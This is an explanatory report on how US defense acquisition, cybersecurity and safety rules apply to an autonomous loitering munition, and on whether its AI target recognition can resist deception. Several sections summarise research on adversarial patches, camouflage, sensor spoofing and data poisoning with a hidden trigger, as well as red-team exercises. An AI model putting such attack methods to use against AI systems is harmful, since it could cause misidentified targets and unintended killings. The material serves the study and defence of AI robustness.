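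The anti-tamper plan is an appendix to the program protection plan. DoDI 5000.83, which governs program protection planning, tells engineers to manage the risks from foreign intelligence collection, weaknesses in hardware and software, supply-chain infiltration and reverse engineering. DAU's *Cybersecurity and Risk Management Framework*, teaching material from the Pentagon's acquisition university, notes that another instruction, DoDI 5000.90, requires the program protection plan to cover cybersecurity too. For the munition, the plan might list the recognition model, the sources of its chips and the people who can change its training data. An acquisition official approves the plan, but the approval does not measure how hard the munition is to attack.

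### The authorization to operate

The requirements for stopping a live takeover come mostly from the cybersecurity rules. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8500.01* (2014) applies to the computers built into weapons as well as to office networks. Before anyone uses such a system in operations, a named official must accept its remaining cybersecurity risk by granting an authorization to operate.

The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (DoDI 8510.01, 2022) sets out the procedure. The program first rates how much harm would follow if the system's information leaked, changed without permission or became unavailable. It uses that rating to select security controls, such as encryption, limits on who can log in, and records of who did, from a standard catalog. Engineers build the controls in, and an assessor checks them. The program then lists the remaining weaknesses,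 with a plan for fixing each one, and the authorizing official decides whether to authorize the system.

Suppose the assessor finds that the Army's munition accepts new software from any maintenance laptop without checking a digital signature. The official could refuse authorization until the contractor fixes this, or authorize the munition for six months on condition that soldiers lock up the laptops. Either decision would comply with the rules. DoDI 8500.01 calls such judgments "risk-based decisions regarding the acceptance and use of systems", so a serious flaw doesn't automatically keep a weapon out of service.

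An authorization also covers less than the word "security" might suggest. DoDI 8500.01 defines cybersecurity as preventing damage to computers and communications, and protecting and restoring them, so that they and their information stay available, intact, confidential and authentic. Jamming the munition's radio link clearly affects availability. But a plywood decoy tank doesn't damage any computer, so a munition with an excellent authorization could still attack the decoy.

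### Six phases of cyber testing

The authorization relies heavily on checking controls one by one. DoDI 5000.89 adds attempts to break in, which it divides into six phases:

1. Testers and engineers work out what the weapon's cybersecurity requirements are and how to test them.
2. They map the attack surface, meaning every route by which an attacker could get in. For the munition, this would include the radio link, the navigation receiver, the maintenance port and the channel for software updates.
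3. Testers look for vulnerabilities with the developers' help, early enough to change the design.
4. Testers act as attackers and try to exploit what they found, while the weapon is still in development.
5. Operational testers look for vulnerabilities again, with the program's cooperation, in the version meant for service.
6. A red team, a group that plays the enemy, attacks the weapon while an ordinary military unit tries to carry out a mission with it.

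Programs repeat the early phases as the design changes, which is the "iterative" testing referred to in Directive 3000.09. In December 2024 the department added a separate instruction on operational testing, DoDI 5000.98, and manuals, including one on AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

The sixth phase is the most relevant to war because it measures whether the unit can still do its job under attack. The result is a report. If the red team diverts two of twenty munitions, that isn't automatically a failure under DoDI 5000.89. The officials who decide on production and fielding must judge whether two is too many, and they may prefer to field the munition and fix the flaw later.

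### The munition on the risk matrix

Directive 3000.09 does not specify who decides when a risk has reached "acceptable levels". The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, largely answers this by defining acceptable risk as risk that "the appropriate acceptance authority" is "willing to accept without additional mitigation".

The standard is for preventing mishaps, which it defines as events that cause unintentional death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. The program assigns each hazard a severity and a probability, and a matrix converts the pair into a risk level.

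| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Spoofing could cause the version of the Army's munition that picks its own targets to attack an American vehicle. False navigation signals would shift the munition's search area onto ground held by American troops.

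*Severity* is easy to rate. Any mishap that could kill someone is Catastrophic, the top category, as is a loss of $10 million or more. The standard matrix puts an uncrewed ship full of missiles in the same column as one loitering munition, because it has no separate categories for weapons that might kill one person, ten or a thousand.

*Probability* is harder. The standard describes Remote as "unlikely, but possible" and says Improbable generally means less than one in a million. Slides from a 2005 conference of the NDIA, a defense industry association, put Remote between one in a million and one in a thousand. According to the slides, a committee chose the figures, and one in a million came from the munitions world, where it "seemed 'unapproachable'".

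Flight tests alone can't establish such low failure rates. Even 300 spoofed flights without a failure would show only that the true rate is below about 1 in 100. That isn't enough to call the mishap Remote, so the risk would still be High. The Army would need about 3,000 flights without a failure to support Remote, and about 3 million to support Improbable. Engineers would instead combine far fewer flights with simulation and analysis, and the risk level would depend heavily on their assumptions.

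A risk's level determines who may accept it. The standard leaves that decision to the department's acquisition instructions, under which a service's top acquisition official accepts High risks, the executive in charge of a group of related programs accepts Serious risks, and the program manager accepts Medium and Low risks. A representative of the troops who will use the weapon must also agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

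Local rules can differ, at least for testing. Under a May 2026 U.S. Air Force supplement, the commander of the Arnold engineering complex, a test center, approves High risks there. The commander doesn't have to coordinate with anyone outside the complex first, but two higher safety offices must be notified of the decision within five working days.

So a High rating moves the decision up to a more senior official, who can still say yes. It doesn't prohibit the weapon.

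Before that decision, the program must try to reduce the risk, and the standard ranks the ways to do this. The best is to remove the hazard, for instance by navigating without satellite signals. The second is to change the design so that the mishap is less likely or less severe. The third is to add safety features, such as a check that breaks off the attack when the satellite position doesn't match the munition's own motion sensor data. Warnings rank fourth, and procedures and training rank last. For a Catastrophic hazard, programs should avoid relying on procedures alone, such as an order not to launch near friendly troops. The program can still take cost and schedule into account. According to *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on borrowing a car-industry safety standard for military systems, MIL-STD-882 does little to define specific mitigations.

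### When the enemy sets the odds

The matrix suits hazards such as a corroding battery, whose past failure rate is a decent guide to its future failure rate. Spoofing is different because an enemy decides when and how to do it.

Suppose tests show that one in ten spoofed munitions accepts the false signals, and that one in twenty of those then finds and attacks an American vehicle. The chance of a mishap is then 1 in 200 for each munition the enemy spoofs. To use the matrix, the program also has to estimate how often the enemy will try spoofing.

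| Assumption about the enemy | Chance of a mishap per munition | Probability level | Risk level | Who may accept it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofs 1 munition in 10,000 | 1 in 2 million | Improbable | Medium | Program manager |
| Spoofs 1 munition in 100 | 1 in 20,000 | Remote | Serious | Executive over related programs |
| Spoofs every munition | 1 in 200 | Occasional | High | Service's top acquisition official |
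| Spoofs every munition and steers it toward American troops, so that half of those misled find a vehicle | 1 in 20 | Probable | High | Service's top acquisition official |

The munition is the same in every row. A program manager who wanted to keep the decision could assume that the enemy will rarely try spoofing, and that might be true on the day of the decision. But if the enemy then discovers that spoofing works, it will spoof as often as it can, and the risk could go from the first row to the last within weeks. The Army could conclude very little from a clean record up to that point. Munitions would also fail together, because those with the same receiver and software would tend to accept the same false signal.

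This use of probability fits badly with Directive 3000.09. The directive scales protection to the *potential* consequences of interference, however likely an attack is, but MIL-STD-882E, which the same clause cites, gives an unlikely mishap a lower rating. It makes more sense to assume that the enemy will attack and estimate only how the munition would respond, which in this example means starting from the third or fourth row. The red-team phase of cyber testing already works this way.

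MIL-STD-882E states that the probability of a software failure "cannot be based on historical data", so for software it replaces probability with the amount of control the software has over dangerous hardware. The reason given is that software is usually specific to one application, not that enemies adapt, but the method also helps with attacks because it avoids guessing how often they will happen.

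Under this method, software that controls a dangerous function with no safe way for anyone to intervene is in the top control category. This includes the targeting software in the version of the munition that picks its own targets. Because the possible mishap is Catastrophic, the program must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. An abort button could move the software down one category, but the work required for a Catastrophic mishap would be the same.

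If the program skips some of this work, the software's contribution to risk is recorded as High under the standard. The program manager must then decide whether to pay for the work or ask a senior official to formally accept a High risk. Even the most demanding part of the standard therefore allows a program to skip the analysis if that official accepts the risk.

### Which of the cited rules still stand?

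Two of the processes behind Directive 3000.09's clauses on protection have changed substantially since 2023, and one of them no longer exists.

**The Pentagon has replaced JCIDS.** Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered its end in a memo dated 20 August 2025. The Office of the Secretary of War's November memo, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), gives faster fielding as the aim. The replacement took effect on 15 January 2026, according to the slides of *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)* (2026).

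The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 still requires the services to design anti-tamper, cyber survivability and cybersecurity measures in accordance with the JCIDS manual, and senior reviewers must check before fielding that they have done so. The services must still make weapons survivable, but the manual the directive cites for the details belongs to an abolished process.

JCIDS was also the only cited rule that worked partly through pass marks, called Key Performance Parameters. A service can still write a survivability threshold into its own requirements, but it might not do so when its leaders want faster fielding. One service official told Breaking Defense that the department could now go much faster, but asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?"

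On 24 September 2025, the Department of War (2025) announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the Risk Management Framework. The new construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operate. In its statement, quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), the department criticized the old framework for relying on "static checklists" and neglecting cyber survivability, which Directive 3000.09 requires. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for 'Machine-Speed' Defense*, Shery Thomas, a Navy technology official, said the hardest part was getting people to stop thinking of security as a three-year approval.

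Programs still need an authorization to operate after the announcement. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), a Pentagon information center's map of the rules as of November 2025, still lists DoDI 8500.01. CTTSO's *Cybersecurity Guidelines for Project Development*, which already uses the department's new name, cites both DoDI 8500.01 and the old framework's DoDI 8510.01, and tells projects to obtain authorization before operational use. The new construct could improve on the old framework if officials actually monitor a weapon's security continuously. That will be easier for a network that is always connected than for munitions stored in crates until launch.

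**The safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, is still in use, with an amendment.** U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is that amendment, Change 1, and the Air Force was still using it in May 2026. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*, a reference page for acquisition staff, explains that programs must assess the hazards of autonomy, AI and autonomous weapons as part of the safety process. A joint working group has since reviewed the standard. DeLuca presented the group's work in 2024 and reported 62 gaps and a possible successor, MIL-STD-882F.

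Two changes in September 2026 affect the supply chain and software updates. The first loosened a check on contractors. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments of contractors' cybersecurity but keep the basic security duties. The department had cited an estimated cost of $593,800 per certification for a small business. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that "Compliance doesn't equal security". That is fair, but a contractor that no outsider inspects may be neither compliant nor secure.

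The second change was a new instruction requiring a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions, which Harper (2026) describes in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. If the Army used AI to rewrite the munition's software quickly after an enemy learned to fool it, this rule would keep a human check on the update but slow it somewhat.

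### A memo that counts delay as a risk

All of these approvals take time, and the Pentagon has begun telling the officials who grant them to treat the delay as a risk. The clearest example is a memo on counter-drone systems that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. The memo wouldn't apply to the Army's loitering munition, but it matters for Directive 3000.09 because some counter-drone weapons can select their own targets. An operator-supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a base may well be exempt from senior review, which would leave the ordinary approvals as the main check on its security.

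According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. When tests point to "low or manageable risk", approving officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals so that troops can use the system while the longer-term paperwork is finished. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that runs the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

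Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reports that the memo also requires the chief digital and AI officer to set up a single department-wide process for approving authorizations to operate. The aim is to cut the wait from months to days or weeks for systems that have passed through testing and validation.

A good argument for this is that an official who refuses a counter-drone system avoids blame for any flaws it has, while the troops at the undefended base bear the consequences. A sensible decision has to weigh the risk of a flawed system against the risk of leaving the base undefended. The memo also keeps some limits, and does not authorize "compromises to public or Service member safety", according to the department's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment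 to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

Even so, the memo makes refusing harder than approving. A refusal requires a signed explanation to an office whose job is to get counter-drone systems into use. The summaries of the memo mention no similar duty to explain an approval to an office responsible for security. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must also record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrected copy, which Hegseth issued on 5 November, changed only which lawyers handle the reviews.

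The effect on security depends on what officials count as "manageable". If a counter-drone gun has an unprotected update channel but will defend a remote base for only three months, an authorizing official could reasonably call the risk manageable, and the gun might save lives in that time. But interim approvals could become permanent if nobody returns to the unfinished work.

The memo's rule on safety reviews raises a problem when enemies adapt. A service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". But an enemy can invent a new way to spoof the gun without anything in the gun changing. An official could argue that the enemy's new method is itself a material change, and Directive 3000.09's monitoring clause would support that argument. However, the official would have to make it under a deadline and sign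 any refusal.

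## Can a weapon's AI be shown to withstand deception?

A weapons program can show that its AI withstands the tricks its testers tried, but no known method can show that it will withstand tricks an enemy thinks of later. In published experiments, even the best defenses fail against some known tricks. A program can therefore meet, to some degree, the 2023 directive's requirement for AI that resists "adversarial attacks and spoofing", but it can't prove that it has done so.

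An old trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, shows that simple tricks can deceive an AI system. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA was developing a system to spot people approaching a squad in a city. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged them to reach the sensor and touch it undetected. All eight Marines who tried succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

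The system had learned what walking people look like, so the Marines could fool it by looking like something else, and they didn't need a copy of the software to do so. Scharre cautioned that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, and a current detector trained on more varied images would probably handle the box better. But in a war, too, opponents would choose their tactics after engineers had finished training the system.

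### How deception works

A recognition model turns the pixels of an image into scores, such as a confidence of 0.9 that one part of the picture contains an armored vehicle. It learns from its training images which patterns go with which label, and these need not be the patterns a person would use. An adversarial example exploits the difference. The attacker looks for the change to the image that makes the model's answer as wrong as possible:

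maximize L(f(x + δ), y), with δ in Δ

Here f is the model, x the image, y the correct answer, L a measure of how wrong the model is, δ the change, and Δ the set of changes the attacker can make. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which changes increase L the most. Without a copy, the attacker can use a similar public model to find changes that often work on the target model too.

For a weapon, much depends on Δ. An enemy that hasn't hacked the Army's loitering munition can't edit its camera feed pixel by pixel, but it can put things in front of the camera. The usual example is a printed patch on a vehicle's roof. The patch has to use colors that a printer can reproduce and shapes smooth enough to survive a distant, blurry view, and it has to work from many angles and in different light. Adversarial camouflage spreads such a pattern over a whole vehicle or a set of clothes.

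Spoofing a sensor works differently, because the model may be working correctly on false input. For example, a heater inside a plywood tank looks like a warm engine on a thermal camera.

Data poisoning is hard to detect by testing because a poisoned model can behave normally until its trigger appears. A munition that has learned to classify any vehicle with a certain painted mark as a civilian truck can pass every test in which no vehicle carries the mark.

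### Patches on car roofs

Most published work on fooling aerial detectors uses cars, which are easier to obtain than tanks. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a common detector that they had trained on overhead pictures of cars. Its mean average precision, a score that penalizes both missed cars and false alarms, fell from 56% on ordinary images to about 6% when they digitally added an optimized patch to each car's roof.

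In a control test, a patch with a random pattern cut the score to 20%, so covering part of the roof accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost. Much of the weakness was therefore a general sensitivity to partly hidden objects, which better training can reduce.

Woo and Lee also compared roof patches with printed strips laid on the ground around the car. In digital images, the strips cut the detector's confidence by 86% and the roof patch cut it by 73%. The roof patch worked better in the field results they report, which come from a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. Seen from about 40 meters up, printed roof patches cut the detector's confidence by 66% to 80%, and strips cut it by 25% to 57%. A tester who relied on simulation would have treated the strips as the greater threat. This matters because the directive tells programs to use automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible" when they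 retest changed software.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested a defense using 843 images from a camera above a side street, apparently the street in Du's study. They used 780 images for training and 63 for testing. Their method blacks out everything except the cars in some of the training images and puts random patches on the cars, so that the model learns to rely on the car itself and ignore whatever is on its roof. They measured the detector's average confidence in cars that were really there. Detectors usually report an object when confidence exceeds 0.50.

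| Test | No defense | Ordinary training on local images | ARMOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Printed patch, made without knowledge of the defense | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Digital patch, made without knowledge of the defense | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital patch, tuned to beat the model | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Motion blur, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Motion blur, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

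The defense helps. With a printed patch on the roof, the undefended detector almost never detects the car, while the defended one usually does. The team then varied its own attack on the defended model in five ways, and the most effective variant lowered average confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. An attacker who knew the defense and kept trying could therefore make the detector miss many cars.

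In the blur rows, the hardened detector's confidence on images without a patch was 0.65, against 0.95 for the detector with ordinary training. A munition diving at a moving vehicle will produce plenty of blur, so hardening might lower the detector's confidence on every flight, even when the enemy hasn't painted a patch.

People can also hide from detectors. In a physical test in *AdvTiles* (2026), people wearing clothing with an optimized pattern evaded person detectors more than 90% of the time from most angles. Ordinary camouflage, which is meant to fool human eyes, had almost no effect.

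These attacks might work less well in a war. *VFACamou* (2026), another paper on camouflage clothing, calls physical camouflage "highly challenging" when drones are watching, because angles and light keep changing. Some of the tests that researchers call physical are also very different from battlefield conditions. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars for its real-world trials. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate in a test with a projector, but the test used too few images for a more standard score to be reliable.

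All of these experiments also involve hiding a real object. Hiding a tank defeats the munition's purpose, but it doesn't make the munition attack anyone by mistake, and unintended engagements are the directive's measure of how well failures have been minimized. Making an ambulance look like a tank would be more dangerous, and these experiments are only indirect evidence about that.

### What the defenses cost

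In adversarial training, the best-studied defense, engineers generate attacks while the model is learning and train it to give the right answer for each one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares the resulting models under a standard set of attacks. Its main test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. Each pixel has three color values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8, which a person would hardly notice.

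| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best on the leaderboard in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Certified model, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.24% (proven) |

The gain since 2018 is large, but the leading model in April 2026, which was published in 2024, still got more than a quarter of the attacked images wrong. On a similar test with 100 kinds of object, the best model in RobustBench scored 75.22% on ordinary images and 42.66% under attack. Neither test resembles a munition's view of a battlefield, but hundreds of researchers have worked on them, so they give a fair idea of how hard the problem is even in a simple setting.

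Adversarial training usually makes a model worse at its ordinary job. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared hardened models from the leaderboard with ordinary models of the same architecture. On ordinary images, the hardened models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on the test with 100 kinds of object. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the loss was 8.5 points. The protection is also fairly specific to the kind of change the engineers trained against. *Auto-ART* (2026) looked at the worst result for ten leaderboard models across several mathematical types of change and found an average gap of 23.5 points.

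Adversarial training has worked less well in detectors for overhead images, where labeled examples are scarce. Wang and colleagues tried it on their street images but left it out of their comparison because it was unstable and did badly in every test. An earlier detector they cite lost 36% of its score on ordinary images.

A certified bound comes closest to proving that a model can withstand deception, because engineers prove mathematically that no change within the set Δ can alter the model's answer for a given image. The certified model in the table is weak, but no change within Δ can push its accuracy on the tested images below 32.24%. The strongest attacks lowered it to 32.64%, so a better attack could lower it by at most another 0.4 percentage points.

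But the guarantee covers only the changes in Δ. A proof about color changes of up to 8 doesn't cover a tarpaulin, and an enemy can use changes outside the set, which engineers chose because it made the mathematics tractable. Some researchers have certified detectors against patches, but Wang and colleagues note that one such method fails against large patches or several at once. Another common method, randomized smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of each image and combines the answers. That can take thousands of runs per frame, a heavy load for a small computer in a diving munition.

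Combining sensors forces the enemy to fool more than one. A thermal camera beside the ordinary one would expose a cold plywood tank, but it would add expense, weight and power use. How much it helps depends on the rule for combining the cameras' reports. Suppose a decoy fools the ordinary camera 60% of the time and the thermal camera 20% of the time, and the two errors are independent. If the munition attacks only when both cameras report a tank, the decoy draws an attack 12% of the time, compared with 60% with the ordinary camera alone.

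The same rule makes real tanks easier to hide, because the enemy has to fool only one camera. If a tank's camouflage works 60% of the time against one camera and 20% against the other, the tank escapes 68% of the time. Letting either camera trigger an attack reverses both results. An army that cares most about not hitting the wrong vehicle would want both cameras to agree and accept missing more tanks. Assuming that the cameras are fooled independently is generous, since a plywood tank with a heater inside is meant to fool both at once.

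Anomaly detection looks for signs that somebody has interfered with the image. One leading method searches for patches and masks them. In an example from the street tests, it found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car with the masked patch. Woo and Lee suggest also checking whether a detection behaves consistently from one video frame to the next. The munition also needs a rule for what to do when it detects an anomaly. If the rule is to break off the attack, an enemy can protect a tank by making it look strange, but that may still be better than diving at something the model can't reliably identify.

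### What the Pentagon has tried

DARPA (2019) launched a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD. Its announcement gave the example of a model that had misclassified an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. According to *GARD*, the program's web page, defenses tended to be "effective only against particular attacks", and DARPA wanted defenses that would work against broad categories of attack.

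GARD produced Armory, a testbed where researchers can test a defense against known attacks in different scenarios; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that covers evasion, poisoning and other threats; and APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches. In March 2024, Matt Turek of DARPA said that the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that some of the tools had gone to the chief digital and AI officer, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

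The program did not deliver the guarantee in its name. DARPA's next effort was a program to attack military AI under realistic conditions. Its web page, *SABER*, describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown". It attributes this to the lack of demonstrated attacks in operational settings and the Pentagon's limited ability to check deployed systems for these weaknesses.

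DARPA's SABER program is meant to build a red team for AI. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (DARPA, 2025) describes a 24-month series of exercises in which the team attacks autonomous ground and air systems in battlefield settings. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the program can't finish before May 2027. The directive required "rigorous" tests of AI robustness in January 2023, more than two years before DARPA set out to develop a realistic way to run them on fielded systems.

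The directive makes the chief digital and AI officer responsible for guidance on how to test AI in these weapons. The officer also works with the Pentagon's other testing offices on common tools, so the officer's own office is a sensible home for what GARD built. But the guidance is meant to describe good testing practice, and the directive doesn't require the officer to decide how often a model may be fooled before it fails. A program could follow every recommended practice and still have no standard for judging its result.

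### What 300 clean flights prove

If the munition completes 300 decoy flights without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. If the true failure rate is p and the flights are independent, the chance of 300 flights without a failure is (1 − p)^300. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 4.9%, so a munition that bad would pass the trial less than one time in twenty. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean flights gives roughly the same limit.) A single failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and five would raise it to about 3.5%.

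The calculation assumes that the flights are a fair sample of what the munition will meet in war. Flights over one test range in one dry week, past the same few decoys, are not independent and may provide little more information than a few dozen flights would.

A worse problem is that the test measures the average failure rate across many tricks, but an enemy can choose the trick that works best. Suppose the testers try 30 tricks, with ten flights each. Twenty-nine of them never work, and the thirtieth works 20% of the time. The munition's average failure rate across the trial is then about 0.7%, so the claim that it is below 1% is true. There is about an 11% chance that the testers see no failures. But an enemy that discovers the thirtieth trick will use only that one, and the failure rate in the war will be 20%.

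Ten clean flights against a single trick show only that the trick works less than about 26% of the time. To show that each of the 30 tricks works less than 1% of the time, the Army would need 300 clean flights against each, or 9,000 in all, and those flights would not show how often any other trick works.

More flights are therefore a poor way to test a weapon against an enemy who adapts. It would be better to let the testers adapt too. The Army could give a red team a copy of the recognition model, let it look for weaknesses and measure how much effort it took to succeed. A commander would learn more from a finding that five specialists with the model needed four months to beat it, and that a team without the model failed, than from a failure rate of 1%. The finding would go out of date as attacks came to require less effort.

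The history of the RobustBench leaderboard supports testing in this way, because it shows that surviving only the designers' own attacks is weak evidence that a defense works. Four of its defenses, published in 2019 and 2020, score below 2% under the standard attacks, though their inventors presumably thought they worked. Another defense scored 18.5% under the standard attacks but fell to 7.4% under a different one.

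### Does fast reprogramming solve the problem?

The directive's requirement for rapid reprogramming is useful because the Army can try to counter each trick quickly if it can't prevent them all. This is probably the right approach to an enemy who adapts, but retraining the model is only a small part of the delay.

Suppose the Army takes 20 days to notice that a new paint scheme is fooling its munitions, 10 days to collect and label pictures of it, 2 days to retrain the model, 15 days to test the new version and 3 days to load it onto the munitions in stock. The paint scheme works for 50 days. If the enemy finds a new one that works every 100 days, the munitions are vulnerable half the time. Retraining twice as fast would save one day, while skipping the tests would save 15, so a commander who is losing munitions will want to skip them.

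The street experiment shows why that would be dangerous. At one stage, Wang and colleagues trained their model only on images with the background blacked out. Its average confidence in cars with a tuned patch rose from 0.25 to 0.59, but it also began to detect cars where there were none, and its precision on ordinary images fell from 1.00 to 0.64. The team found the problem because it also tested the model on ordinary images, and fixed it with a further round of training on mixed images. A service that tested its update only against the new paint scheme would have sent out a munition that was better at finding disguised tanks but more likely to attack other objects, such as sheds.

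The directive's retesting rule would apply here, because it requires tests to show that "critical safety features have not been degraded". A sensible program would keep a library of every earlier trick and every kind of civilian vehicle, and run each new version against all of it in simulation before a smaller number of flight tests. That could cut the 15 days substantially, but flight tests would still be needed, because simulation ranked the threats so badly in the car experiments.

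The update path also needs protection. A digital signature lets the munition reject software that didn't come from the Army, provided the signing keys stay secret. It doesn't protect against poisoned data in a genuine update. Wartime updates are especially exposed because the new pictures come from the battlefield, where the enemy controls much of what the cameras see. The enemy could paint a white stripe on its tanks for a month, wait for the Army to retrain on the footage, and then paint the stripe on ambulances or remove it from the tanks. Somebody therefore has to check what the model has learned, which delays an update the commander wants quickly.

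### Good enough for what?

A defender of these weapons could accept all of this but argue that it sets the wrong standard, since no weapon withstands every countermeasure and people fall for decoys too. On this view, the munition needs to work well enough where the Army will use it, and better than whatever the Army would use instead.

The war in Ukraine supports part of this reply. In the 2024 talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre pointed out that most drones there were remotely piloted and useless without their radio link, and that jamming was causing very high losses. A munition that is fooled by paint one time in four may still destroy more tanks than one that loses contact with its operator on the way.

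As another alternative, the talk describes a Ukrainian developer's drone that Scharre watched finish its attack alone after the pilot had locked it onto a target. The software used no sophisticated machine learning. It fixed on some pixels and kept them in the center of the picture. Smoke might well break such a lock, but the software has no recognition model that a specially designed patch could fool, and a person has already decided what the target is. The munition that picks its own targets also has to do better than this simpler weapon, at least when the pilot can see the target before the link fails.

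The comparison should also account for repeated errors. A drone pilot who wastes a munition on an inflatable tank can warn the other pilots that evening. Munitions that share one model will keep making the same mistake until the Army updates them, so a piloted weapon and an autonomous one with equal failure rates in testing may perform very differently after a month of war.

The setting matters even more. In open desert, where the only vehicles for miles belong to the enemy, fooling a munition usually just wastes it, and the Army can buy more. The car experiments are reasonably good evidence for that case, because they measure how often a vehicle escapes. In a town, the Army would also need to run its own test of how easily someone could make an ambulance or a friendly truck look like an armored vehicle.

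## How have US weapons fared when testers attack them?

Most of the public results are bad. Test teams have repeatedly taken control of conventional weapons, often with simple tools, and some programs left known flaws unfixed until the next team exploited them. The Pentagon has published very little about how autonomous weapons perform in such tests.

### An hour to get in, a day to take control

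The best-known evidence is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The auditors read reports of cyber tests conducted between 2012 and 2017 on selected weapons, most of which were still in development. They also interviewed the military's test organizations, the National Security Agency and officials from nine major weapons programs.

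In one test, two people got into a weapon's computers in an hour and had full control in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons programs had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default passwords, which testers looked up online. One team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Another could watch the operators' screens live and manipulate the system.

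Some weapons did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not people who could physically reach it. Others had protections that looked adequate on a checklist. One of these limited what each user could do but didn't encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them.

Operators often didn't notice the testers. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted one system to imitate an attack, the operators didn't suspect anything, because unexplained crashes were normal for it. Another system's alarm correctly flagged the intruders, but it was always red and people had stopped paying attention to it.

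This matters more for a weapon without a crew, such as the Army's loitering munition, because nobody is aboard to notice a problem such as a frozen screen. If no operator is supervising the version that picks its own targets, and its software can't detect the intrusion, the first sign of trouble may be an attack on the wrong vehicle.

Some programs also left known flaws unfixed. One had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the remaining ones to take control. Officials said they had worked out a solution but never implemented it, and they blamed contractor error. In another test, the team exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified. These individual cases don't show what share of known flaws programs usually fix.

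### How much the 2018 study can prove

The study can't be used to estimate a failure rate because the auditors chose the programs on purpose instead of at random. They also withheld the weapons' names for security reasons and looked only at major programs, generally those expected to cost more than $480 million to develop or $2.79 billion to buy. A program for cheap drones would often be too small to qualify.

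These results are also a poor test of today's rules. Officials told GAO that the department had had cybersecurity policies for decades but had applied them to weapons only in the previous few years. The instruction that now governs weapon cybersecurity dates from 2014, and a weapon that testers attacked in 2015 had usually been in design for years by then. The results therefore better show how weapons fared when programs thought about security late. Some of the flaws may also have disappeared before the weapons entered service.

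Other limits on the tests made the weapons look safer than they were. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system, while a determined enemy could spend months or years. Some targets were off limits, such as a contractor's corporate network that one weapon relied on. The testers also tended to imitate attackers of low to moderate skill.

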